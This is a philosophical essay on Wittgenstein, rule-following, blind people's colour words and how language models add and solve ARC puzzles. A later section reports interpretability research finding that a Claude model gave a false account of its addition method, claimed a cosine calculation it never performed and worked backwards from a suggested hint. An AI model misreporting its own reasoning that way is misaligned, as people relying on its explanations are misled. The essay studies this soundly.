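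Suppose the god lets the country last. Within a month the children have learned to multiply, builders have used their sums, and nobody would hesitate to say that these people calculate. When did they begin? Wittgenstein raises a similar question in §157, where living creatures are trained as reading-machines. An untrained pupil sees a written word and by accident makes roughly the right sound. A bystander says he is reading, and the teacher says he isn't. The pupil goes on to get more words right, until the teacher says, "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein says it makes no sense here to ask which word the pupil read first, unless someone lays down a definition, such as the first word of the first fifty he gets right in a row.

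Wittgenstein contrasts this pupil with a machine that turns marks into sounds, perhaps as a pianola does. One could say that the machine read only after certain parts had been wired together, whereas the change in the pupil was a change in his behaviour. If calculating is similar, there need be no first sum in the god's country, and not every act of calculating needs a history of use before it. In §199 he says that following a rule, making a report and playing chess are customs. A custom takes longer than two minutes, but later use can help to establish it, just as earlier use can.

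### Breakdowns, and Turing's machines

A machine that came about by accident also can't break down. If the cat crosses the keys again tomorrow and the display shows 510, nothing has gone wrong, because nobody built the machine to multiply. Once the shopkeeper relies on it, 510 is a fault that he can have repaired. Wittgenstein's remarks about the machine and its drawing (§§193–194) describe people who overlook this because they treat the machine as a symbol of its own motion. Raleigh says in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* that they take for granted a distinction between how the machine should work and how it will behave. Kripke made a similar point against the suggestion that a machine could embody what someone means by "plus". He argued that what counts as a malfunction depends on the designer's intentions, and a designer might even want the wires to melt.

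*Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise* traces Wittgenstein's comparison between rules and machines to kinematics, the general science of machines, which flourished in the early twentieth century, when he was an engineering student. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, reports that Wittgenstein first drafted his remarks on the comparison after a discussion group in the summer of 1937 with the mathematician Alan Turing and their friend Alister Watson. She reads the remarks as a response to Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Both accounts may be right, since Wittgenstein could have drawn on kinematics to respond to Turing.

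Turing's paper describes what we now call a Turing machine. It works on a tape divided into squares, reads one symbol at a time, and has a finite table that specifies what to write, where to move and which part of the table to use next. Turing introduced it by comparing it to a man computing a number. A person can carry out such a program without insight or ingenuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes. Wittgenstein later wrote, "Turing's 'Machines'. These machines are *humans* who calculate."

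One can take this as praise or as a reprimand. Floyd takes it as recognition that Turing had analysed a step in formal logic as something a person does with a table of rules. On a more hostile reading, Wittgenstein is reminding Turing that only the people were calculating. Both readings also fit Wittgenstein's remark in Part IV of the *Remarks* that if calculating looks like the action of a machine, the human being doing the calculation *is* the machine.

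### Whether Wittgenstein rules machines out

In §359 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think, then whether it could be in pain, and remarks that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. In §360 an objector protests that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He writes that people speak of thinking only in the case of human beings and things that resemble them, though they also speak this way about dolls and, no doubt, spirits.

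Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, divides interpreters into those who use these remarks against artificial intelligence and those who find the two compatible. The first group includes Hubert Dreyfus, who thinks nobody can program a form of life, and Stuart Shanker, who wrote about Wittgenstein and Turing in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis* (1987) and again in a 1998 book. According to Penco, Shanker thinks in the later work that a mechanistic picture of the mind leaves no room for calculation as something one can do correctly or incorrectly. Shanker finds the remark about Turing's machines obscure, but takes it to bring out the difference between mechanically following a rule and following a mechanical rule.

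A clerk who adds a column of figures while thinking about lunch is following a rule mechanically. A mechanical rule is one that takes no ingenuity to apply, such as "if the square is blank, write 1". A person can still break such a rule by writing 0 in a blank square. Dividing a calculation into tiny steps therefore makes each step easy, but doesn't turn it into something that merely happens. Nor does a device follow a rule just because the steps it goes through are small.

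This is a good argument against locating rule-following in the mechanism alone, but it doesn't show that nothing with a mechanism could follow a rule, because people have mechanisms inside them too. A reconstruction by Gerard Casey, which Penco discusses, has the same gap. Its premises are that only human beings and what is sufficiently like them can think, and that machines are not sufficiently like them. Ruling machines out for good requires the further premise that no machine *could* ever be sufficiently like a human being, and it is difficult to see how anyone could know that in advance.

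Other readers think Wittgenstein leaves open the possibility that a machine could calculate. Xu says that Shanker's criticisms apply to the older kind of artificial intelligence but not to networks. That seems only half right, since a network is also a mechanism, and we can still ask what makes its outputs correct. Neumayer suggests that dealings with robots may bring them into our form of life. He relies on a remark in which Wittgenstein imagines a person who produces information automatically while others treat it like any other information. Penco sides with the compatibilists but warns against equating artificial and human intelligence too easily. Raleigh finds Wittgenstein ambivalent. On his reading, an inorganic device could count as calculating if its words and behaviour fitted together in a rich enough pattern, with the right surroundings and history.

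The texts favour Raleigh's reading, although Wittgenstein seems to have changed his mind. In the *Blue Book*, dictated in 1933–34, he treated talk of a thinking machine rather like talk of a number's colour. By §360 he is concerned instead with what is like a human being, and his inclusion of dolls suggests that he had no strict standard in mind. But the phrase "the right surroundings and history" doesn't specify what the history has to be.

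### What a hoverfly is supposed to do

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan has the most developed account of how a past could set a standard. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), she discusses male hoverflies, which intercept passing females. To meet a female, a male has to turn through an angle that depends in a regular way on how fast her image crosses his eye. He can't state this rule or think about it, but Millikan holds that conforming to it is one of his biological purposes, because turning this way enabled his ancestors to reproduce. If he turns through the wrong angle, he fails to fulfil that purpose, just as a heart does when it stops pumping.

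Kripke's sceptic could propose a bent rule that differs from the straight one only at some speed that no hoverfly has ever met. The bent rule fits all the ancestors' turns as well as the straight one does. Millikan answers that the exception played no part in explaining how those turns led to offspring, so the flies don't have the purpose of conforming to the bent rule. Her answer improves on a bare appeal to dispositions, because a fly can be disposed to do something other than what it is supposed to do. But she assumes that the straight rule explains the ancestors' success better than the bent one does, and a determined sceptic will ask why. She may well have to answer, as Lewis does, that some ways of going on really are more alike than others.

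Nobody's ancestors survived by working out 68 + 57, but Millikan argues that people inherit ways of learning whose purpose is to produce new abilities. In her view, a new ability gets its purpose from those ways of learning and from the learner's experience. On this account, the woman who says "125" has a history that includes both her lessons and the evolution of learning.

The accidental machine and the two-minute man have no such history, so on Millikan's view neither has anything to get wrong. She accepts this for a similar case of Donald Davidson's, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy talks as Davidson does, but Millikan says it has no beliefs or intentions. Wittgenstein's cases don't commit him to anything so strong. If the god's country lasts for a month, its people have customs, and he would have no reason to ask whether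 natural selection had shaped their ability to learn. Millikan does have to ask this, and it isn't obvious what she should say about these people.

Failing at a purpose is also different from breaking a rule. When the second car's engine died at the red light, it failed to do what engines are for, but the car was not following the rule "stop at red" when it halted at the line. A history of selection can explain how something can malfunction, but something more is needed to distinguish the woman who braked from the car that stalled.

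### Training as a history

A language model's training resembles the history Millikan requires, since the network has its present connection strengths partly because earlier versions of it did certain things successfully. No networks had to breed or die, but animals don't have to breed or die to learn by trial and error either, and Millikan counts that learning too.

Someone could fill a second network with random numbers and, by extraordinary luck, get exactly the connection strengths of a trained one. Both networks would write 500 after "25 × 20 =", but on Millikan's account, only the trained network is supposed to write it.

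The network's purpose depends on how it was trained. If training rewarded it only for predicting text, its purpose was to match what people wrote, mistakes included. If an automatic checker compared its answers with products calculated by a reliable program, correct answers kept its connections in place, and multiplying is a better candidate for its purpose. Even so, giving the product differs from giving what the checker accepts wherever the checker has a fault. Philosophers have long argued over a similar choice about whether frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark specks, are after food or specks. Millikan can say that a frog is after food, because specks that weren't food never kept a frog alive. But a wrong answer that the checker accepts strengthens the network's connections just as a right one does. We can call that answer a mistake only by mentioning what the developers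 wanted the checker for, and they learned arithmetic from other people.

Wittgenstein's next example in Part V fits this situation better than the accidental machine does. He imagines a "human calculating machine", a person trained to read through the proofs of a mathematical system, nod after every correctly drawn conclusion, and shake his head and stop at a mistake. He says this creature could be imagined as otherwise perfectly imbecile. It has had plenty of training, and its nods are reliable. But it would nod at a proof that a floor needs 500 tiles and then do nothing when somebody ordered 50. Its signs have no use outside mathematics, or at least none that it takes part in.

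A language model is not otherwise imbecile in this way, since it can also produce sentences about tiles, floors and deliveries, including a correction that 50 is too few. Researchers have begun to trace how such models add, but by the standard of §157 their findings would not settle whether a model calculates. What happens to the 500 afterwards would matter more. If the lucky network and the trained one both spent a year in the shopkeeper's back office, working out orders and revising totals after complaints, Millikan would still have to treat their early work differently because only one of them was trained. The shopkeeper would have no reason to do so, and Wittgenstein's cases don't give him one.

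## Blind speakers and colour words: how much of the usual body is required

People born blind use colour words for things they have never seen, much as the networks in the shopkeeper's back office would revise orders for boxes they had never lifted. A sighted child learns "red" partly because red things already look alike to her. When an adult hands her a red cup and says the word, she can go on to red bricks by herself. A blind child doesn't have the reaction this lesson builds on, like a boy who never cried when he fell and so gave his aunt no occasion to teach him "hurts". Yet blind adults talk about red cars and grey skies, and their listeners rarely find this odd.

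John Locke wrote in 1690 about a blind man who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Readers have usually concluded that a blind person can memorise facts about colours but can't really understand them. Wittgenstein was less pessimistic. In *Remarks on Colour*, he asks whether one can describe to a blind person what it is like for someone to see, and answers that blind people learn a great deal about how they differ from the sighted.

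### Lemons, cars and stop signs

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 adults who were blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. Participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects, and the study measured agreement as the chance that two people from the same group gave the same word. Sighted people agreed with one another far more than blind people did. In one study from the same laboratory, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did.

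The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that two objects of the same kind would have the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons would probably match and two cars probably wouldn't, but that two stop signs would match, even though stop signs are manufactured like cars. The more a thing's colour matters to its function, the more likely participants were to expect a match (the correlation was 0.60 for blind participants and 0.55 for sighted ones). As a control, the researchers asked whether two people would do the same thing with an object. Both groups gave higher ratings to artefacts than to natural things such as leaves, so they weren't just assuming that natural things are more uniform than manufactured ones.

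Blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast between natural things and things like cars than sighted participants did. But when the researchers asked about invented objects that an explorer might find on an island, the groups no longer differed. Nobody could remember the colour of an invented object, so both groups had to rely on what they understood about colour in general.

Participants could give similar explanations for a thing's colour even when they disagreed about what the colour was. Rosen reports in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* that polar bears might be described as white to blend in with the snow, or black to absorb heat. Someone who says "black" has the colour wrong, but she knows that dark things warm up in the sun and that an animal's colour can help it survive, so her mistake is more like forgetting to carry when adding than like answering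 5 to 68 + 57.

Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, concludes in a notice from the National Eye Institute that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. Sighted people seldom have a reason to tell one another that bananas are yellow, although the sentence is easy to learn. They are more likely to discuss whether the bananas are ripe, or why someone would paint a nursery black.

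### Working out how colourful a book is

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, studied how blind people might reach such judgments. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours various artefacts would have. The 60 artefacts came in 30 pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped one object serve its purpose but was useless or distracting in the other.

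The researchers also put the questions to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. In the table, 1 would mean that two sets of estimates ranked everything in the same order, and 0 that they had no relation. The last column concerns how much more colourful one object in a pair was than the other. (It compares group averages, whereas the middle column averages the correlations of individual participants, so only figures in the same column are comparable.)

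| | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Blind people agreed considerably with sighted people, though less than sighted people agreed with each other. The two groups also gave different reasons. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that these books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Both groups' estimates followed other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be to each object almost as closely as they could (0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people).

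Hauptman and colleagues infer from the last column that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. They may be right, but with only 30 pairs the gap between 0.51 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. GPT-4's explanation for the manual is more revealing. It began "Most I've seen", though the model had never seen a manual, so it can't be a true account of how the model arrived at its estimate. The blind participant's explanation, by contrast, could be her actual reason for her answer.

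Other studies find more differences between blind and sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes earlier work in which both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age say so too, but less strongly.

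According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the similarity of colour words also shows up in different parts of the brain, in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related regions in blind people. In §157, Wittgenstein judges whether a pupil can read by the pupil's behaviour. By that standard, what blind people can do with colour words matters more than this difference, which doesn't show that they fail to share the words.

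### Two black socks

Suppose a woman blind from birth is sorting laundry with her brother, and he tells her that two socks match because both are black. She remembers buying a navy pair and knows that navy can pass for black in poor light, so she asks whether he is standing under the hall lamp. He takes the socks to the window and finds that one is navy. She has corrected a sighted person's use of "black", although she has never seen black or navy.

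She does rely on him to look, but speakers often rely on one another in this way. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and argued that he still meant elms by "elm" because other people could tell. But Putnam could have learned the difference from a book about trees, whereas no lesson will enable her to pick out the navy sock by its colour.

Her colour judgments also differ from her brother's in where their justification ends. If someone asks him why he calls a tomato red, he can only say that it looks red, and he has reached bedrock. She can answer that someone told her, or that the tomato is soft, soft tomatoes are usually ripe, and ripe tomatoes are usually red. Her reasons end somewhere else, perhaps in her trust in what people tell her. She can still be right or wrong about the tomato and find out which, so on any ordinary standard she takes part in talk about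 colour, though her reasons depend on other people who can see it.

In an imaginary village where everyone has been born blind for five generations, people may still say "white as snow", as their ancestors did. But if one villager says that a goat is brown and another says that it is grey, nobody can look, and there are no sighted visitors to ask. The villagers might keep some colour words as set phrases, or give them new uses, but they would no longer have a practice of saying what colour a goat is. So a community of blind people could not have sustained this practice, although a blind person living among sighted people can share in it.

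### Madeleine

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a sixty-year-old woman with cerebral palsy who had been blind from birth. Her family had always done everything for her, so she had never used her hands, even to read Braille. She had learned from books that other people read to her, and Sacks found her fluent and well read.

Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used Madeleine's case against the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had maintained since the 1960s that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Lenat argued that if Madeleine could become fluent with almost no use of her body, a computer without a human-like body could too.

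Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body in the sense that mattered, with needs and feelings, and an inside and an outside. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, add that Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger emphasised her sense of front and back. Much ordinary language depends on these features of having a body. When a character in a novel was starving, or felt someone creeping up behind him, Madeleine could connect the words with something in her own life.

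Sacks's story helps Dreyfus here. Sacks was mainly interested in her hands, which had normal sensation although she had never learned to use them. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach, and one day she was hungry enough to reach out and take a bagel. She later became a sculptor. If she could learn to use her hands at sixty, she hardly lacked a body before then. Collins and Evans, who want to use the case against Dreyfus, concede that Sacks is not a reliable source on her language because he had a different purpose.

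The British sociologist Harry Collins sided with Lenat about Madeleine but not about computers. In a 1996 review of Dreyfus's work, he argued that Dreyfus had confused an individual's body with the bodies of the people around her. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a society of talking lions would have no word for chairs like ours. But a lion cub that was capable of conversation could grow up among people and learn to talk about chairs as they do, "in spite of its funny legs". On this view, what the cub could learn to talk about depended on the company it kept. Collins thought computers could not be intelligent because nobody could bring them up in a society in this way.

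### Learning a practice by talking

Collins developed this view from his own experience. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and found that he could discuss their work with them, and even argue with the director of the project, without being able to do any of it himself. He calls this ability interactional expertise, which is an understanding of a practice gained through immersion in the talk of its practitioners. He distinguishes it from reciting facts because fluent speakers also pick up a great deal that nobody puts into words.

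*Interactional Imogen* (Collins 2020) points out that the physicists need this ability too. Each does one or two kinds of practical work and understands the rest mostly by talking to colleagues. A manager can run the project without doing any of the practical work. If Dreyfus were right that nobody can understand a practice without being expert at it, it would be hard to explain how these people work together.

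Collins and Evans propose a bold version of the idea, the strong interactional hypothesis, on which a person who has only talked about a practice can in principle do as well in a test involving language alone as someone who engages in it. They test this with the imitation game, an adaptation of Turing's proposal for testing machines. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, a fellow member and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. In a game about gravitational waves, nine physicists compared Collins's answers with a real physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

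In 2007 Collins and Evans tested the hypothesis on blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about what they see. They expected to find where it failed, and were "genuinely surprised" when they did not. *The modified imitation game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) reports a different version of the test, in which blind and sighted people described what they think about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other participants then judged which descriptions were genuine. They included blind people, sighted people who rarely met blind people, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. The researchers concluded that people can acquire a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with that group.

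A reviewer in American Scientist found some of Collins and Evans's experiments strange because they treat normal colour vision as a kind of expertise. The objection to the word "expertise" seems fair, since nobody acquires colour vision by joining a group. But this makes the experiments more interesting for the question of natural reactions, because they test whether talk can make up for the lack of a reaction that other people have without being taught.

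A more serious limit, which Collins and Evans acknowledge, is that it is hard to show that someone who passes the games learned only from talk. A blind person who describes a busy street has walked along it, heard the traffic and felt the kerb under her foot. The games also deliberately exclude everything but words. A judge who could hand over two socks and ask for the navy one could easily tell a blind person from a sighted one.

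The hypothesis applies only to individuals. Collins says a group of people who only talked could not develop the language of a practice, because they would have no practice to talk about. He and Evans suggest that an individual's grasp of such a language would also wither or become distorted without continued contact with practitioners, as would have happened to the colour words in the blind village. They add that this still needs testing.

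### Which body a speaker needs

In 2020 Collins called his earlier agreement with Lenat "over-hasty". He changed his mind after imagining someone trying to learn the language of the heptapods, the aliens in the film *Arrival*, whose brains might be too different from ours for a human to learn it. In retrospect, he thought cats and dogs showed the same thing. Many grow up in human families, with as much company and conversation as a baby gets, but none learns to talk. Immersion therefore works only on a suitable brain. Human brains evolved along with human bodies, and Madeleine inherited such a brain although her body was very unusual. A computer did not inherit one, so her fluency doesn't show that a computer could become fluent.

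Collins now distinguishes three meanings of "body". An *individual body* is what one person has, with its particular abilities. A *species body* is the typical body of a species, whose evolution shaped the brains of its members. A *generalised body* has senses, a front and a back, and a feeling for up and down. Madeleine's individual body could do very little, but she had the other two, whereas a computer without robotic parts has none of the three.

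These distinctions help settle part of the dispute. Collins is right that people can understand a skill without having practised it, and blind people's knowledge of colour supports him. Lenat's argument fails because, as Dreyfus points out, Madeleine had a body. Collins and Dreyfus still disagree about whether a speaker needs a generalised body. Collins thinks Dreyfus's side has not shown that a speaker does, partly because nobody has said how many of its parts and senses a body could lose before it was no longer enough.

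Collins's own argument about brains isn't conclusive either. Human brains evolved in human bodies, which explains how we came to have them but doesn't show that nothing else could do the same work. Collins leaves this open, and in 2020 he thought that deep learning, the method behind language models, was promising but not yet good enough. Language models have since become fluent in writing and cats haven't, although a cat's brain and body are far more like ours. Similarity to us is therefore a poor guide to which learners will produce fluent sentences.

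Collins has not concluded that these models understand as people do. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins 2024), he argues that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation, and that models lack the early upbringing through which people first join a society. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare how models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. They describe physicists who decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field, and trace the decision largely to unspoken knowledge that the physicists had built up by talking to one another. Much of that talk presumably never reaches a model's training text. On this account, a model's main disadvantage compared with Madeleine is that it lacks her sixty years of conversation with people who knew her.

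### One strand at a time

In §67 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares extending a concept to spinning a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres rather than from one that runs through its whole length. A person's share in a language is similar, in that it can survive the loss of any one fibre, or even several, but not all of them. Blind people lack sight but still have the other fibres. Deaf people lack hearing, and *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) reports that deaf adults, too, have a rich knowledge of words for what they can't perceive. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned language through touch.

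The speakers in these cases rely heavily on the reactions and experiences they share with sighted people. The woman with the socks has had cold feet, has dressed for work, and wouldn't like her colleagues to laugh at her. The participant who said that colours grab a child's attention has been a child and has presumably known others. Madeleine was hungry, enjoyed company, and could hear from a voice whether someone was pleased with her, so the people who taught her to speak could draw on the same reactions that help other children learn from praise and correction. These cases show that natural reactions can substitute for one another to a surprising degree, but they leave open whether a learner could do without any.

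Collins says in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016) that a human being with a body but no social upbringing is unimaginable, but that an agent with a social upbringing and no body raises interesting questions. We could not answer these questions by studying human beings, because a baby who felt no hunger, warmth or touch would be unlikely to live long enough to learn to talk.

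## Language models that add and complete patterns: the same answers by which rule

The blind woman who infers from a tomato's softness that it is red applies the same word as her brother, though she reaches the verdict by a different route. The pupil in §185 writes the same numbers as his teacher up to 1000, though he has understood a different rule. Language models now match people's answers on a huge range of sums and puzzles, and in any given case they could be reaching the answer by a different route under the same rule, or following a different rule.

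Suppose two children work out 36 + 59. One adds the units, carries 1 and adds the tens, while the other adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1. Both get 95, and each could use the other's method as a check. If they had different rules, there would be some sum, perhaps one they never do, where their answers differed even though neither had made a mistake.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used 30 million components called features to build a more readable substitute for parts of the network. A feature often becomes active for something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. The researchers mapped which features activated which others on the way to an answer, then tested such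 maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other handles only the last digits and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer.

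Other models add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a paper on an older model called GPT-J, compares the model's method to rotating the dial of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, for example, turning nine marks forward from 6 leads to 5.

Neither model carries a 1 as schoolchildren do, but a wrong answer wouldn't necessarily reveal this. If the rough estimate had come out near 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also what a child gets if she forgets to carry.

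Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the same features outside sums. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When completing a reference to that volume, the model predicted 1995, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Wittgenstein thought that mathematical signs must also have a use outside mathematics. Dating a journal volume is a modest example of such a use, though the model's part in it is still to produce text.

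The researchers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful maps cover only a small part of what the network does. A trace of one sum can't prove that a model adds rather than quadds, but a child's written working can't prove that about the child either. So the evidence supports the view that the model follows the same rule as people but by a different method, at least for sums of this size. Earlier models often failed on much longer sums, but those failures are a poor guide to current systems, which can write out the steps or run a program.

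### A false account of a correct answer

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add directly, without such hints.

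In §236 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how. He asks whether we should say that they don't calculate, and adds that there is a family of cases. The model belongs somewhere in this family but, unlike the prodigies, it produces an account of its method, though a false one.

The account is false only as a description of how the model got the answer. Adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens does show that 36 and 59 make 95. A teacher who simply knows the sum might explain it to a pupil in the same way, and nobody would object. But the question was how the model got the answer, and the reply presented steps as having taken place when they hadn't.

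People give false accounts too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In one respect the shoppers did worse than the model, because one of four identical pairs can't have been better made, whereas carrying the 1 is a good way to get 95. So giving a false account of one's own thinking isn't unique to machines, and it doesn't show that the answer came from a different rule.

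Anthropic found a more worrying case when it asked a Claude model for the cosine of a number too large for it to handle easily. The model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hint. In doing so it followed a different rule, as well as using a different method. Someone who gives whatever answer the questioner suggests will agree with someone who calculates only as long as the suggestions are correct.

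### Puzzles that ask for the same change again

Sums have an agreed method that settles which answer is right, but in the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver has only examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the first grid has been changed in some way to make the second. The solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The examples fit endlessly many rules, as the series 2, 4, 6, 8 does.

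One of these rules counts as correct largely because people find it natural. François Chollet, who designed ARC in 2019, based it on assumptions that he wanted to match innate human ones as closely as possible, such as that the world contains objects and that one can count them. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers also used human agreement to select the puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle and at least two had to solve it independently, so a puzzle that everyone continued differently would have been rejected.

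Models have caught up quickly. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025), which runs the competition, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026 it was reporting scores above 90 per cent. Frontier systems now give most of the expected answers, so researchers have begun to study which rules the systems use to reach them.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 simpler puzzles from the ConceptARC collection, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside". They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. People had earlier done the same puzzles with the grids shown as pictures.

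In one puzzle, the solver has to find the colour in the middle of a row. A human participant wrote a rule to that effect. Claude's rule was to take the values that appear least often, put them in ascending order, and return the second smallest. These invented rows show how the two rules can agree and then part:

| Colour codes in the row | Middle colour | Second-smallest code |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 |
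| 4, 6, 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |

Claude's rule fitted all the examples in the real puzzle and gave the right answer for the test grid. A different test grid could have shown that it wasn't the intended rule, just as the number the pupil wrote after 1000 showed that he wasn't following the intended rule.

When o3 and Gemini answered correctly, the rule they gave was unintended or wrong about 27 per cent of the time. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. o3's best score on the puzzles was 77 per cent and people's was 73 per cent, so a reader judging by scores alone might conclude that o3 understood the puzzles at least as well as people did.

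The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from these figures. The researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19 per cent of people's correct answers, because participants had given no rule or an unclear one. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would have been about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well under 20 points.

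Beger and colleagues checked the models' stated rules against their grids and found that the two matched in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. This check can't show how a model arrived at a grid, so it doesn't remove the doubt that the sum 36 + 59 might raise about stated rules. The model's claim to have carried the 1 would pass the check too, since carrying gives 95. But it is a reasonable check on which rule the answers fit, and in these puzzles different stated rules do sometimes lead to different answers. In another puzzle, people saw that they had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour code, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's grid for the test was wrong.

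So these are different rules, but that does not have to mean the models have a stranger sense of similarity than ours, because they were given digits while people were given pictures. Digits have an order, so 3 is more than 2, but green in a picture is not more than red. People might also have used that order if they had been given rows of digits, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

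When the models received pictures instead, the result was almost the reverse. With programming tools, o3 got only 29 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. For many of the grids it got wrong, o3 had found the same rule as people but misapplied it. A score for correct grids can therefore understate agreement about a rule as well as overstate it.

### Recognising the test

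Training may have taught models something about ARC in particular. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, so the model's training data must have included this colour code.

Beger's team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the digits replaced by symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, and so on. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, the model's scores fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23 per cent in both runs to 17 and 13.

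The researchers infer that the model had come to rely too heavily on the usual code, perhaps by using shortcuts based on the numbers. If so, it was following a different rule from the intended one even in the puzzles where the shortcuts gave the right answers. But the model could also have had the intended rule and applied it less reliably to unfamiliar signs, as someone who can add in ordinary numerals might stumble over Roman ones. The lower scores fit both explanations, and they come from a preliminary test of a single model.

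### Using one rule in five ways

A person who understands a rule for changing a grid can usually also spot an example where somebody has applied it wrongly. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses this idea in a five-part test of language models. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, sort five examples into right and wrong, invent a new example, repair a corrupted one, and work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

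They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary test, but passed all five parts on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, this share fell to between 1 and 8 per cent.

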